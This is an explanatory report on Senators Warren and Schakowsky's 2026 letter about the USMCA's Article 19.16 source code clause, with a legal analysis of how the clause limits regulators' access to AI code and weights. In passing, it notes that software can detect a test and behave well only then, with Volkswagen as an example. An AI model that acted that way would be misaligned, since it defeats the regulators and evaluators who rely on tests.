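# Senator Warren's charge that AI companies use trade deals to escape oversight

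## The July 2026 letter and the trade agreement it concerns

On 22 July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Representative Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, both Democrats, wrote to Jamieson Greer, the United States Trade Representative. They accused lobbyists for large technology companies of using the review of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) to keep the workings of AI systems from regulators. They asked Greer to resist the lobbyists and to remove the agreement's protection for source code from any revised text. The Office of Rep. Schakowsky (2026) published the four-page letter, and Reuters reported it on 23 July.

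Greer heads the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the United States. Three weeks before the letter, he declined on the government's behalf to extend the USMCA beyond 2036. The agreement stayed in force, but its terms were open to negotiation.

### The USMCA and its joint review

The USMCA, which Canadians call CUSMA, replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994. It took effect on 1 July 2020, after Congress approved implementing legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Mexico-Canada (USMCA) Trade Agreement*. Most arguments about it concern physical goods such as cars and steel. Blanco (2026), in *What ‘Not Renewed’ Means*, puts US goods trade in 2025 at $872 billion with Mexico and $716 billion with Canada, the two largest US trading partners.

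Chapter 19, the digital trade chapter, covers software, data and online services. Its text, in the International Trade Administration's *Chapter 19 Digital Trade* (2023), limits what governments may do. They may not charge customs duties on software or films sent electronically, or treat another member's digital products worse than comparable ones. They may not stop companies from moving business data across borders, with an exception for legitimate public policy. They also may not make a company keep its computers in the country as a condition of doing business there. Article 19.16, the source code article, is two paragraphs long and limits when a government may demand source code or the algorithms expressed in it. The chapter does not cover what governments buy for themselves.

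These limits bind the United States as much as Canada and Mexico, which is why Warren and Schakowsky treat a trade clause as a matter of domestic regulation. Negotiators finished the text before generative AI reached the mass market, as *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, points out. ITIF wants the chapter kept and extended, while Warren and Schakowsky want part of it removed.

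The opportunity for either change arises because the USMCA, unlike NAFTA, has an end date. Under Article 34.7, in the International Trade Administration's *Chapter 34 Final Provisions* (2023), the agreement lapses on 1 July 2036, 16 years after it took effect, unless all three countries choose to continue it. On the sixth anniversary, the Free Trade Commission, made up of Greer and the Canadian and Mexican trade ministers, must hold a joint review. Each country must state in writing, through its head of government, whether it wants another 16 years. If all three say yes, the term runs to 2052 and the next review comes within six years. If any country declines, the commission meets every year for the rest of the term, and the three leaders can still extend the agreement in writing at any time before it expires.

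This arrangement was a compromise. The first Trump administration had proposed that the agreement expire after five years. Canada, Mexico and much of American business objected that no one could plan investments on those terms. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) describes the result as a renewable term with regular reviews, meant to keep the agreement from becoming outdated as NAFTA had.

The three countries can extend the agreement without changing it, or change the source code article without extending the agreement past 2036. To amend it, all three must agree in writing and then obtain whatever approval their own laws require. In the United States that might mean a vote in Congress, though Blanco notes that there is no precedent for the present situation. So neither Greer nor the lobbyists can change Article 19.16 without Mexico and Canada, but the US government can gain leverage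 by withholding its consent to an extension. A country can also leave on six months' notice.

Greer withheld US agreement to extend the USMCA at the first joint review, on 1 July 2026. His statement, USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026), cites the agreement's "shortcomings" and the US trade deficits with Mexico and Canada, and mentions neither AI nor digital trade. *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), an alert from the law firm White & Case, reports that Mexico and Canada both backed an extension and that every existing right and obligation remains in effect. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2026), whose members include Google and Meta, made the same point about existing rights and obligations on 1 July and said it supports renewal. US and Mexican negotiators were holding their third round of talks the week Warren and Schakowsky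 wrote their letter.

### Source code, algorithms and model weights

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write in a language people can read. Software companies usually convert it into a form that only machines handle well and ship that version, so a regulator who buys the product still cannot read the source code to see how it works. An algorithm is the method that the code carries out. Chapter 19 defines it broadly as a "defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or getting a result, which covers both a routine for sorting names and a formula for ranking loan applicants.

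An auditor who has the source code of a conventional loan-scoring program can find the line that marks down applicants from a certain postcode. An auditor can learn much less from the source code of a modern AI model, because programmers do not write most of the model's behaviour. They write code that trains the model and code that runs it. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, until the model's outputs come close to what the developers want. Two chatbots can run on identical source code and behave quite differently because their weights differ. An auditor with only the code would learn how the model does its calculations, but very little about whether it will give a teenager dangerous advice. The weights alone are not much easier to interpret, since they are billions of unlabelled numbers, so most of what people know about a model's behaviour comes from running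 and testing it.

A rule about source code does not automatically cover AI models. Chapter 19 defines "algorithm" but not source code, and it does not mention model weights. Warren and Schakowsky fairly describe the weights as "core parameters that dictate an AI system's behavior", and much of their alarm is that the treaty's protection might be extended to weights.

### What Warren and Schakowsky alleged

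They first object to the existing agreement. They say the USMCA already prevents its members from making companies share source code "outside of open investigations", and that this goes well beyond what companies need to protect their intellectual property from theft. Their paraphrase is looser than the treaty's text. The exception in Article 19.16 also covers inspections, examinations, enforcement actions and court proceedings, and the prohibition applies to demands a government makes as a condition of allowing software to be imported, distributed, sold or used.

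The lawmakers then say that lobbyists want to add a bar on governments' requests for information about how model weights operate. For this they rely on *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*, a December 2025 analysis by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns against these provisions. The group had read the comments that technology companies and their associations sent to USTR after it opened a public consultation in September 2025. The allegation therefore rests on an industry opponent's reading of public filings, not on knowledge of what anyone has said in the negotiations. The lawmakers quote none of the filings and name no company or association as the source of the proposal.

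Much of their trade argument has similarly narrow support. For the claim that such clauses would constrain Congress and the states, they cite an explainer by Daniel Rangel and Lori Wallach of the advocacy group Rethink Trade. For a related claim, they cite only a magazine article by Wallach. The argument may still be right, but the two citations should not count as independent confirmation because Wallach wrote or co-wrote both.

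Warren and Schakowsky argue that if regulators may see an algorithm only once they have a specific case, they cannot screen systems in advance, and companies can deploy harmful ones with little fear of being held to account. The harms they list are prices set by surveillance of individual customers, monitoring of workers, online scams, and chatbots that hold sexual conversations with minors or may push young people in crisis towards self-harm. They also argue that because the treaty binds the United States too, a stronger clause would restrict American regulators along with foreign ones. They connect this to the industry's efforts within the United States, where by their figures technology companies have spent $100 million lobbying against AI regulation and have backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

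The link between the harms and Article 19.16 is weak. The two lawmakers do not name an AI rule that the article has stopped or weakened, and they do not explain which of these harms a regulator would have caught by reading source code. Investigators can see a chatbot's conversations with children, for instance, without reading its code.

They write that any revised USMCA "should eliminate source code secrecy provisions" and that Greer should refuse to add new ones. They also put six groups of questions to him, with answers due by 5 August 2026. In three of the groups, they ask whether administration officials have talked with technology executives or lobbyists about AI source code secrecy, updating the digital trade chapter, or the joint review, and if so who took part, when, and with what result. In another, they ask what treaty language the administration has sought in order to preserve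 the power of local, state and federal officials to regulate AI. They also ask Greer to commit to signing no trade agreement that would override that power.

In the remaining questions, Warren and Schakowsky ask whether officials agreed, formally or by "a mutual understanding", to secure secrecy provisions in trade deals in return for donations to President Trump's campaign, his inaugural fund, his presidential library fund or the new White House ballroom. They also ask who donated. They offer no evidence that anyone made such an agreement.

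*Warren, Schakowsky Press Trump Admin on Whether Big Tech Lobbyists Are Scheming* (Office of Sen. Warren, 2026), the press release that accompanied the letter, calls it "a new investigation". In practice, it is a written request that Greer had no legal duty to answer, because individual members of Congress cannot issue subpoenas.

In November 2025, a group of House members had already asked USTR to revise the same provisions, arguing that audits of AI systems and repairs to people's own equipment require access to source code and algorithms (Office of Rep. Jayapal, *Jayapal, Goodlander Urge USTR to Revise USMCA Provisions*, 2025). The following month, Warren and two other senators pressed Greer to publish his objectives for the review (Office of Sen. Warren, *Warren, Luján, Smith Press Trump Trade Representative to Reveal Whether Giant Corporations*, 2025). The July letter combined the concerns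 about the source code clause and lobbyists' access, and added the question about donations.

### How the press reported it, and the missing reply

Most people who know of the letter probably learned of it from news reports, which differ from it in important ways. Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026) reported that Warren wanted Greer to "strengthen requirements" so that regulators could obtain key information about AI models without a formal investigation. Warren and Schakowsky instead asked for the removal of a prohibition. If the three countries deleted Article 19.16, each government would be free to write a disclosure rule, but the deletion itself would not require any company to disclose anything.

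Reuters also wrote that the agreement "currently only requires disclosure of AI model details during government investigations", but the USMCA requires no such disclosure. It restricts governments from demanding source code and algorithms, while allowing them to do so in particular cases, and does not refer to AI models. Reuters also checked the industry's filings, which the lawmakers had not quoted, and found that in October 2025 CCIA had listed the forced disclosure of model weights among the "threats" to trade in AI services. The industry is therefore concerned about weights, but complaining about foreign rules is not the same as proposing a treaty clause.

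The Next Web's *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight* (2026) presents a wider version of the charge. It reports that, according to Warren, the industry is "converting contested AI rules into trade concessions", but this wording is the technology news site's summary and does not appear in the letter. The article then moves from the USMCA to bilateral deals that the Trump administration has negotiated with other countries, and from source code to non-discrimination clauses, which are promises not to treat American digital services worse than comparable ones. It suggests that such clauses could affect the European Union's rules for online platforms.

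Warren has made arguments of that kind elsewhere. *Warren Presses Trade Ambassador Greer on Trump Admin Special Favors* (Office of Sen. Warren, 2026) describes a letter, announced on 1 April 2026, in which she accused the administration of using tariffs to help technology companies evade safety rules, after an episode involving Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. The July letter touches on this in a sentence about a trade war that compels foreign governments to drop digital regulations, and some of its questions refer to trade deals in general. But it makes no argument about non-discrimination clauses. A clause that limits demands for source code and a clause against discrimination would restrict different laws in different ways, so evidence about one does not settle questions about the other.

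USTR and the trade associations did not immediately respond to Reuters on 23 July, and The Next Web found no answer from USTR or the companies either. The 5 August deadline passed, and by early December 2026 no public reply from any of them had come to light, though Greer may have answered privately. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), maintained by ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, recorded no change to Chapter 19 as of 18 October and had located no formal proposal by the three governments on AI source code or model weights. USTR is taking written comments for the 2027 joint review until 12 January 2027.

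## What the USMCA source code article forbids, permits and can enforce

Article 19.16 stays in force as signed until the three governments agree to change it. According to the International Trade Administration's copy of Chapter 19, no member country may require the transfer of, or access to, the source code of software owned by a person of another member country, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software, or products containing it, in its territory. Regulators and courts may still demand code for particular cases. Critics' summaries often leave out one of these phrases, and each phrase affects which laws the article covers.

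### The prohibition, phrase by phrase

The article covers both transfer, where a government makes a company hand over a copy of its code, and access, where government staff may read the code on the company's own machines. A regulator therefore cannot avoid the article by inspecting the code without taking a copy. The text also doesn't specify who receives the code, so it covers demands to disclose it to a regulator, a local business partner, an outside auditor or a repair shop.

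A regulator can still learn a lot without the code. If officials suspect that a loan-scoring program gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes, they can make the company run it on ten thousand invented applications and report the results. The company doesn't have to hand over the code or give anyone access to it, so Article 19.16 does not apply. Nor does the article apply to incident reports, complaint records, or tests that an agency runs on the finished product.

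It is less clear how far the article protects algorithms. Suppose a country admits credit-scoring software only if the seller explains in writing how the software ranks applicants. The seller might object that the chapter defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps, so explaining the steps gives access to the algorithm. The government would answer that the article protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", not a description written for the public. The government's argument seems stronger, since Article 19.8 of the same chapter lists transparency among the key principles of data protection. But the wording does not rule out the seller's reading, and a detailed enough explanation would amount to the algorithm itself. It is also unclear whether model weights count as source code or an algorithm.

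The demand must also be a market-access condition, meaning a requirement a company must meet before it can import, distribute, sell or use the product. A rule that bars a company from selling a product until it deposits the source code plainly qualifies. "Use" probably also covers online services where the program runs on a server abroad and no copy crosses the border.

It is less clear whether the article forbids a law that requires every software company to file its code once a year, and fines those that refuse, but leaves their products on sale. On a narrow reading it does not, because filing is a legal duty and not a condition of sale. The negotiators could have banned all compulsory disclosure, so the words about import and sale must limit the ban. On a broad reading, a duty that falls on everyone who sells software is a condition of sale whatever the penalty. Otherwise, any government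 could escape the article by replacing a sales ban with a fine. The article's second paragraph, which permits investigators to demand code, gives the broad reading some support. Investigators do not usually demand code as a condition of sale, so the negotiators would have had little reason to add this permission if the prohibition were narrow. Both readings are defensible, and the choice between them determines whether a great deal of regulation is allowed.

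A government can probably require companies to disclose source code as a condition of benefits it is free to withhold. Article 19.12, a similarly worded rule in the same chapter, covers where companies keep their computers. Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian Statement on Implementation* (2020), the Canadian government's official reading of the agreement, says a government may still reserve a subsidy or tax credit for companies that keep their computers in the country. By the same logic, a country could offer research money only to developers who open their code.

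Unlike Warren and Schakowsky's letter, Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) acknowledges the market-access condition, describing the article as a limit on requiring disclosure as a "condition precedent" to import, sale, use or distribution.

### Whose software the article protects

The prohibition covers only software "owned by a person of another Party", where a "Party" is a member country. Canada owes this duty to American and Mexican owners, and the United States owes it to Canadian and Mexican owners. Read literally, Article 19.16 does not protect an American company's software from American rules.

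When Jayapal (2025) and other House members asked USTR to revise the article, they quoted it with an ellipsis in place of the words about ownership and ended the quotation before the market-access condition. The shortened quotation reads like a general ban on access to source code. Both omitted phrases bear on the members' argument that the article undermines repair laws and AI rules.

Article 1.5 of the *United States - Mexico - Canada Agreement* (2018) defines a person of a Party as a national, which includes a permanent resident, or an enterprise "constituted or organized under the law of a Party". A company's nationality therefore depends on where it is incorporated, not on who owns it or where its engineers work. A California company's subsidiary is Canadian if it is incorporated in Ontario, and a Chinese group's subsidiary is American if it is incorporated in Delaware. Canada and Mexico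 owe the Delaware subsidiary's software the same protection as any other American company's.

Some parts of the agreement let governments deny benefits to companies that use such arrangements. Global Affairs Canada explains that Article 15.11, in the services chapter, lets a country deny that chapter's benefits to a company that outsiders control, or to a shell company with no real business in the region. Chapter 19 contains no such article.

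Protection therefore depends on which company in a corporate group owns the code. The treaty does not define ownership, but the owner is most naturally the copyright holder, not a firm that only has a licence. On a literal reading, an American group that moved its copyright to a Canadian subsidiary would gain protection against American rules and lose it against Canadian ones. Many programs also have several owners, because developers build them partly from other people's components. If an American carmaker installs braking software that a Canadian supplier owns, a US rule requiring access to the car's code before sale would conflict with the article where the rule covers the supplier's software.

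The ownership phrase leaves a government free to regulate its own companies, which weakens the claim that the treaty constrains American regulators but does not refute it. Legislators rarely write laws for domestic companies alone. A US law that covered every seller of hiring software would also cover Canadian and Mexican owners, and could breach the agreement as applied to them. Congress or a state legislature could exempt those owners without violating the chapter's non-discrimination clause, Article 19.4, which allows a country to treat another member's digital products better than its own. But legislators would then have to explain to American companies why their Canadian and Mexican competitors faced a lighter rule.

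Canada's official explanation of the article does not support a wider reading. Global Affairs Canada repeats the ownership phrase without comment and nowhere suggests that a government owes the duty to its own nationals.

It is also unclear whether the prohibition binds American states and Canadian provinces, since it begins "No Party shall" and a Party is a country. Leblond, a public policy scholar at the University of Ottawa, raised this point in *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* about the Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose electronic commerce chapter was the model for Chapter 19. Leblond asked trade lawyers whether "Party" included lower levels of government, and the law professor Debra Steger replied that it meant the nation-state.

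State laws may still fall under the USMCA, because in international law a country generally answers for what its states and provinces do. Global Affairs Canada assumes this when it promises to consult the provinces in disputes over provincial measures. Congress also wrote a procedure for state laws that conflict with the agreement.

### What regulators and courts may demand

The second paragraph allows a regulatory body or court to require a company to preserve its source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, and make it available to the regulatory body. The demand must be for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", and the authorities must guard against leaks. A footnote adds that code disclosed this way does not lose its status as a trade secret.

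This list covers more than Warren and Schakowsky's "open investigations". An investigation usually starts from a suspicion, but inspections and examinations need not. Bank supervisors examine banks on a schedule, and food inspectors visit factories where nobody has complained. A regulator that decided to examine the ten largest sellers of hiring software this year and another ten next year would have a good case under the text for requesting each company's code, even if none had done anything wrong.

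The two lawmakers have a stronger case when they complain that regulators cannot screen products in advance. The word "specific" must exclude something, most likely a standing requirement that every seller file code before anyone has decided to look at it. It is less clear whether an agency could require code when it approves products one by one. An agency that reviews each medical device before it goes on sale could call every review a specific examination. A company would reply that any government could then require code for every product by calling its approval process an examination, which would make the prohibition meaningless. The agency's position would be better if it asked for code only when something in an application gave it a reason to, rather than automatically.

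The permission also mentions only the regulatory body as a recipient of the code. It would not cover a law that made companies open their code to independent auditors, academic researchers or repair shops before a product could go on sale, unless the auditor was acting for the regulator. This is the strongest part of the House members' argument about repairs and AI audits, but the press release from the Office of Rep. Jayapal overstates it by presenting the USMCA as a ban on access to the code itself. A manufacturer may still give its code to anyone, and the article does not affect a repair law that requires only spare parts, manuals and diagnostic tools.

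### Exclusions and exceptions

Article 19.2 excludes two subjects from the digital trade chapter. One is government procurement, which the treaty defines as a government acquiring goods or services for its own purposes and not for commercial resale. A city that buys software to rank applications for public housing can insist on seeing the source code, and Global Affairs Canada confirms that Article 19.16 does not apply to such purchases. This exclusion removes most of the problem for AI systems that governments themselves use.

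The chapter also does not apply to information that a government holds or processes, or that someone holds for it, or to measures related to that information, "including measures related to its collection". A panel would be unlikely to accept this exclusion as a defense of a law requiring companies to deposit source code with the government. A lawyer might argue that the code becomes government-held information once it is deposited, which would make the law a rule about collecting information, but the same argument would excuse nearly every demand that Article 19.16 forbids.

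If a rule falls under the prohibition, a government can still defend it under the general exceptions. The International Trade Administration's *Exceptions and General Provisions* (2023), the text of Chapter 32, applies three paragraphs of Article XIV of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) to the digital trade chapter. They cover measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order; to protect human, animal or plant life or health; or to secure compliance with laws that are themselves consistent with the agreement, such as laws on fraud, privacy and safety. In an annex to Chapter 19, the three countries agree that measures necessary to protect against the sexual exploitation of children count as protecting public morals. That would help a government defend a rule about chatbots and minors.

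All three paragraphs cover only measures that are "necessary". A USMCA panel would probably follow the test WTO tribunals have developed for this. They weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much it restricts trade. They then ask whether the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure that protected people equally well. The opening words of GATS Article XIV also bar a government from applying the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries or disguises a restriction on trade.

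A government that required code from every seller would struggle to justify that rule over the alternatives. The complaining country would propose tests of the finished product, backed by access to the code in particular cases, which Article 19.16 allows. The defending government would have to show that this was not enough, perhaps because a program can contain a hidden back door or behave well only when it detects a test. That argument might succeed for software in medical devices, but it would be much harder to make for all software.

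Scholars have doubted for some time that these exceptions leave governments much room. Leblond cites the trade lawyers Andrew Mitchell and Neha Mishra, who think the GATS exceptions are too limited to deal with every reason for restricting data flows. Leblond also cites another author who doubts that laws requiring local data storage could pass the necessity test. All three were writing about data rather than source code, but the test is the same.

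The drafting of Chapter 19 points the same way. Article 19.11, on moving data across borders, has its own exception for any "legitimate public policy objective", and Article 19.16 does not. The exceptions in Chapter 32 still apply to Article 19.16, because they cover the whole digital trade chapter. Leblond reads Article 19.12, on where computers are located, more strictly. It also lacks a public policy exception, and he says a government can depart from it only in its own dealings. But Global Affairs Canada says expressly that a country may rely on Chapter 32 for rules about where computers are located, and the same must hold for source code.

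The security exception is wider. Under Article 32.2, a country may apply any measure "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The regulating country is thus the main judge of necessity, which would make it easier to defend inspecting the code of software that runs a power grid. Global Affairs Canada nonetheless holds that another member could challenge the grounds before a panel, so a government could not count on winning just by labeling a consumer protection law a security measure.

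Canada alone has one further exception. Apart from some provisions on tariffs and television programming, the agreement does not apply to Canadian measures on cultural industries, which include the distribution of books, films and music. Canada could argue that the exception covers a demand to see how a music service ranks songs. The United States could then respond with a measure of equivalent commercial effect, without first winning a dispute.

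### The narrower clause in the Trans-Pacific Partnership

The negotiators of the USMCA had an earlier source code clause to draw on. The United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017, and the other eleven countries, including Canada and Mexico, signed a revised version in March 2018. Like the USMCA article, Article 14.17 of the revised version forbids governments from requiring source code as a condition of import or sale, and protects only software owned by a person of another member. Leblond compares the two clauses, which differ in four respects.

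| | Trans-Pacific Partnership, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Mass-market software, but not software used for critical infrastructure | Software of every kind |
| Algorithms | No mention | Protected if expressed in the source code |
| Orders to change code so that it complies with the law | Expressly allowed | No mention |
| Access for specific investigations, inspections and examinations | No equivalent | Expressly allowed, with safeguards |

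The Pacific clause covers fewer programs than the USMCA article. It excludes a bank's custom-built credit model and a power station's control software, which the USMCA covers. Teresa Scassa, whom Leblond quotes, saw the USMCA's broader coverage as a possible concern because governments use more and more software in important systems. The procurement exclusion addresses much of that concern when the government buys the software, but not when a private company runs the power station.

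The USMCA, on the other hand, is the more permissive of the two for a regulator who wants to inspect mass-market software. Scassa, thinking of litigation over self-driving cars, welcomed its express permission for investigations and court cases.

Leblond considers the lack of a clause on changes to code a step backwards, because another member could now challenge a Canadian order to modify a harmful algorithm as disguised protectionism. Article 19.16 seems to pose little danger of this, since it restricts demands for the transfer of code or access to it, and a government can order a company to stop its program from rejecting older applicants without seeing the code. Such an order might breach the non-discrimination clause if it singled out foreign products, but a permission to modify code would not have protected a discriminatory order, because the Pacific clause allows changes only to comply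 with laws that are consistent with the rest of the agreement.

### How one country enforces the article against another

Only governments can bring a case under Chapter 31, the USMCA's general dispute procedure, so a software company that objects to a foreign disclosure rule has to persuade its own government to bring one. The governments first hold consultations, which the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcing International Trade Obligations in USMCA* describes as confidential. If these fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, which takes written arguments, holds at least one hearing, and decides by consensus or majority vote.

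A panel cannot strike down a law, and a government willing to accept retaliation can keep its law indefinitely. When a panel finds a breach, the two governments have 45 days to agree on a remedy, which according to Global Affairs Canada may be repeal of the offending measure, compensation, or something else both accept. If they cannot agree, the complaining country may retaliate by suspending benefits under the agreement, for example by raising tariffs on the other country's goods. The retaliation may not exceed the harm the breach caused, and the losing country may not retaliate in turn. Either side can return to the panel to dispute the amount or whether the breach has ended.

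No panel has yet ruled on Article 19.16, or on any other part of the digital trade chapter. The Trade Agreements Secretariat's *Chapter 31 (Dispute Settlement) Disputes*, the official register, listed ten panels as of May 2026. Five concerned workers' rights at particular workplaces in Mexico, and two concerned Canadian dairy quotas. The other three concerned American tariffs on solar cells, the rules for deciding which cars count as North American, and Mexico's restrictions on genetically engineered corn. USTR's *Chapter 31 Disputes*, as of September 2026, also listed American complaints about Mexican energy policy and Canada's digital services tax, neither of which appears in the register as a panel case. Every claim about what the source code article forbids, including those above, therefore rests on its wording.

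### The agreement's force in American law

Warren and Schakowsky fear that the digital trade rules threaten the power of Congress and the states, and Public Citizen likewise contends that the rules limit what both can do to hold large technology companies to account. Congress anticipated part of this objection when it approved the agreement. Under section 4512 of the U.S. Code's *Customs Duties* title, any USMCA provision that conflicts with a law of the United States has no effect. If Congress required every AI developer to deposit its source code, American courts would apply that statute rather than Article 19.16.

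State and local laws have less protection. A court may declare one invalid for conflicting with the USMCA, but only in a case that the United States brings for that purpose. Nobody else may base a claim or defence on the agreement, or challenge the action of a federal agency, state or local government in court because it conflicts with the agreement. If a state fined a technology company for withholding its source code, the company could not use the agreement as a defence.

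Public Citizen's claim therefore holds in some respects but not others. The source code article does not limit Congress under American law, but it does under international law, because if Congress passed a conflicting law, the United States would be in breach and Canada or Mexico could retaliate. The article limits the states more, but the federal government decides whether to sue them. An administration that disliked state AI laws might be able to use Article 19.16 against some of them, and one that opposed the article could choose not to.

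### One deposit rule in three situations

Suppose a legislature requires anyone who sells software for screening job applicants to deposit the source code with a regulator before the first sale, so that officials can check it for discrimination.

If Canada passed this law, a Delaware company that wanted to sell its own program to Canadian employers would have to deposit the source code as a condition of sale. The article prohibits this because Canada would be requiring the transfer of source code for software owned by an American person. The permission for specific examinations would not apply, because Canada would demand the code from everyone before its officials had chosen anything to examine. The procurement exclusion would not apply either, because the buyers are private employers.

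Canada would have to rely on the general exceptions, and could argue that the deposit is necessary to secure compliance with its laws against discrimination. The United States would answer that Canada could test the program on invented applications and demand a particular seller's code when the results looked suspicious. Canada would probably lose, unless it could show that such tests miss a kind of discrimination that its officials would find in the code. If it lost and kept the law, the United States could raise tariffs on Canadian goods, up to the value of the trade that American software companies had lost. Canada would have a far stronger case, and keep most of the benefit, if it redrafted the law to let the product go on sale, require test results from every seller, and let its regulator examine the code of companies it selected.

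Suppose Illinois passes the same law and applies it to the same Delaware company. Article 19.16 does not apply, because an American person owns the software and an American state is making the demand. Even if the article did apply, the company could not invoke the treaty in court. The article would apply only if someone in Canada or Mexico owned all or part of the program, for instance because the company used a component owned by a Toronto supplier or had moved its copyright to a Canadian subsidiary.

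Finally, an Ontario company that owns a competing program wants to sell it in Illinois. In this case the law breaches the article on its face, and the United States would have to rely on the same exceptions as Canada did, with the same poor prospects. The company cannot use the USMCA in an Illinois court to justify refusing to deposit its code. It can complain to the Canadian government, which can demand consultations with the US government and then a panel. If the panel found a breach, the US government could sue Illinois to have the law declared invalid as it applies to Canadian and Mexican software, offer Canada compensation, or accept retaliation.

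Illinois could also exempt software with Canadian or Mexican owners, but it would then regulate American companies more strictly than their Canadian and Mexican competitors. Without the exemption, Canada could retaliate only up to the value of the trade its companies had lost, which might be small for one state's rule on one kind of software.

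## The case that trade rules shield AI companies from oversight

Critics of Article 19.16 want governments to be free to pass laws such as one requiring every seller of hiring software to deposit its code before the first sale. They argue that officials often have to look for harm from an AI system before they have grounds to investigate anyone, but the article lets them demand code only case by case. They add that a treaty is harder to change than a statute, so technology companies can get from trade negotiators what they failed to get from Congress.

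Daniel Rangel and Lori Wallach set out most of this argument in 2023 at Rethink Trade, a program of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies. Public Citizen and a group of House Democrats make much the same case about the USMCA, as does the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a progressive research institute.

### Finding harm before there is a case

An applicant rejected by a hiring program sees only the rejection, so no single applicant can tell if the program marks down everyone over fifty. If nobody complains, the regulator may never open the investigation that would entitle it to see the code. Public Citizen warns in its *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025) that officials may struggle to establish "bona fide grounds for an investigation" without seeing the code first. A regulator that has to wait for those grounds can offer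 redress only after someone has documented the harm. The group compares this to letting drug companies sell medicines that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved.

The comparison with the FDA supports review before sale better than it supports access to code. The FDA relies heavily on trials of the finished medicine, and Article 19.16 already lets a government require tests of finished software. But the FDA also makes manufacturers disclose what is in a drug and how they make it, which is closer to what Public Citizen wants.

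Volkswagen is a better example of why tests may not be enough. It sold millions of cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them, so regulators who tested the finished cars got misleading results. Public Citizen argues that scrutiny of the code could have prevented this. Researchers eventually exposed the cheating without the code by measuring exhaust on the road, but by then the cars had been on sale for years.

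Officials can sometimes reach a firm conclusion without reading the code, but access to it may make their work cheaper and easier. Dorobantu, Ostmann and Hitrova make this point in a 2021 primer for trade negotiators, written at the Alan Turing Institute, which Public Citizen quotes in *Making NAFTA Worse*, its longer analysis of the agreement. The savings matter most to a regulator with a small staff. For the same reason, Public Citizen wants outside auditors to have access in countries whose governments have few experts of their own.

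Rethink Trade extended the argument to generative AI in July 2023. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Tech Firms Seek to Hijack Biden's Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) Negotiations* (2023), secrecy rules would thwart the safeguards in the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Those safeguards were testing before deployment, independent evaluation, algorithmic impact assessments, and continued monitoring. Leading AI companies had just promised to let outsiders evaluate their systems before release. Rangel replied that the promise did not cover every company, and that governments need the power to require a review if a company breaks it.

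Rethink Trade overstated the conflict, because a government can require all four safeguards without asking for source code. Rangel's point about voluntary promises still holds when an evaluator needs the code.

### What case-by-case access leaves out

Rangel and Wallach's first paper, in March 2023, dealt with government reviews that don't target a particular suspect. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Investigation Reveals Big Tech's Ploy* (2023) summarises their claim that the source code article would ban governments from "prescreening or conducting general reviews" of AI code for discrimination or breaches of labour law. Of almost 200 agreements with digital trade rules, they counted only 11 that protect algorithms in this way. They called the USMCA's version the most extreme because it also appears to stop governments from requiring a description of an algorithm.

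A company can usually write an impact assessment, which explains how a system works and whom it might harm, without including any code. If the article covers such descriptions as well as code, it threatens a large share of the AI laws that legislatures have considered, rather than mainly those that require the code itself. The wording favours the narrower reading but doesn't settle the matter.

Civil rights groups made this argument in a May 2023 letter to the White House, published by the Center for Digital Democracy (2023). They warned that new secrecy rights "could thwart" audits for racial bias. Public Citizen (2024) lists the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP among the groups involved. The groups were more careful than Rethink Trade, and admitted that they could not know how the exact language would affect civil rights while the negotiations were secret.

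The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the digital trade rules, attacked a memo that Wallach emailed in January 2023 to Katherine Tai, then the U.S. Trade Representative. The Chamber called it "delusive" to suggest that the rules stop governments from reviewing code in a specific investigation. That criticism does not address the published complaint, which is about reviews outside any specific investigation.

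Public Citizen wrongly says the USMCA limits access more strictly than the Trans-Pacific Partnership does. Of the two agreements, only the USMCA expressly permits access for investigations.

The critics also doubt that the treaty's general exceptions would protect a law that breached the article. In a 2022 paper for Public Citizen, Rangel counted 48 cases in which governments had invoked the equivalent exceptions at the WTO, and found that two had succeeded. Public Citizen and the Members of Congress (2025) led by Pramila Jayapal and Maggie Goodlander both cite this count, mainly against the USMCA's rules on data. The failure rate in these cases can't be applied to public-interest laws in general, because governments have little reason to challenge a law they expect a panel to uphold. But a legislature that had to rely on the exceptions would be taking a serious risk.

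A trade rule can also weaken a law without ever leading to a dispute. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, warned that accountability would suffer if trade law restricted access to code (Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits*). She later used a freedom of information request to obtain internal European Commission documents about drafting the EU's AI Act. According to the news report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, the documents show that the Commission's trade department made several requests to the officials drafting the act. The Commission restricted public authorities' and outside auditors' access to source code, citing a digital trade agreement. That agreement was not the USMCA, but the episode is the critics' best evidence that such clauses affect AI legislation.

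### The laws the critics say are at risk

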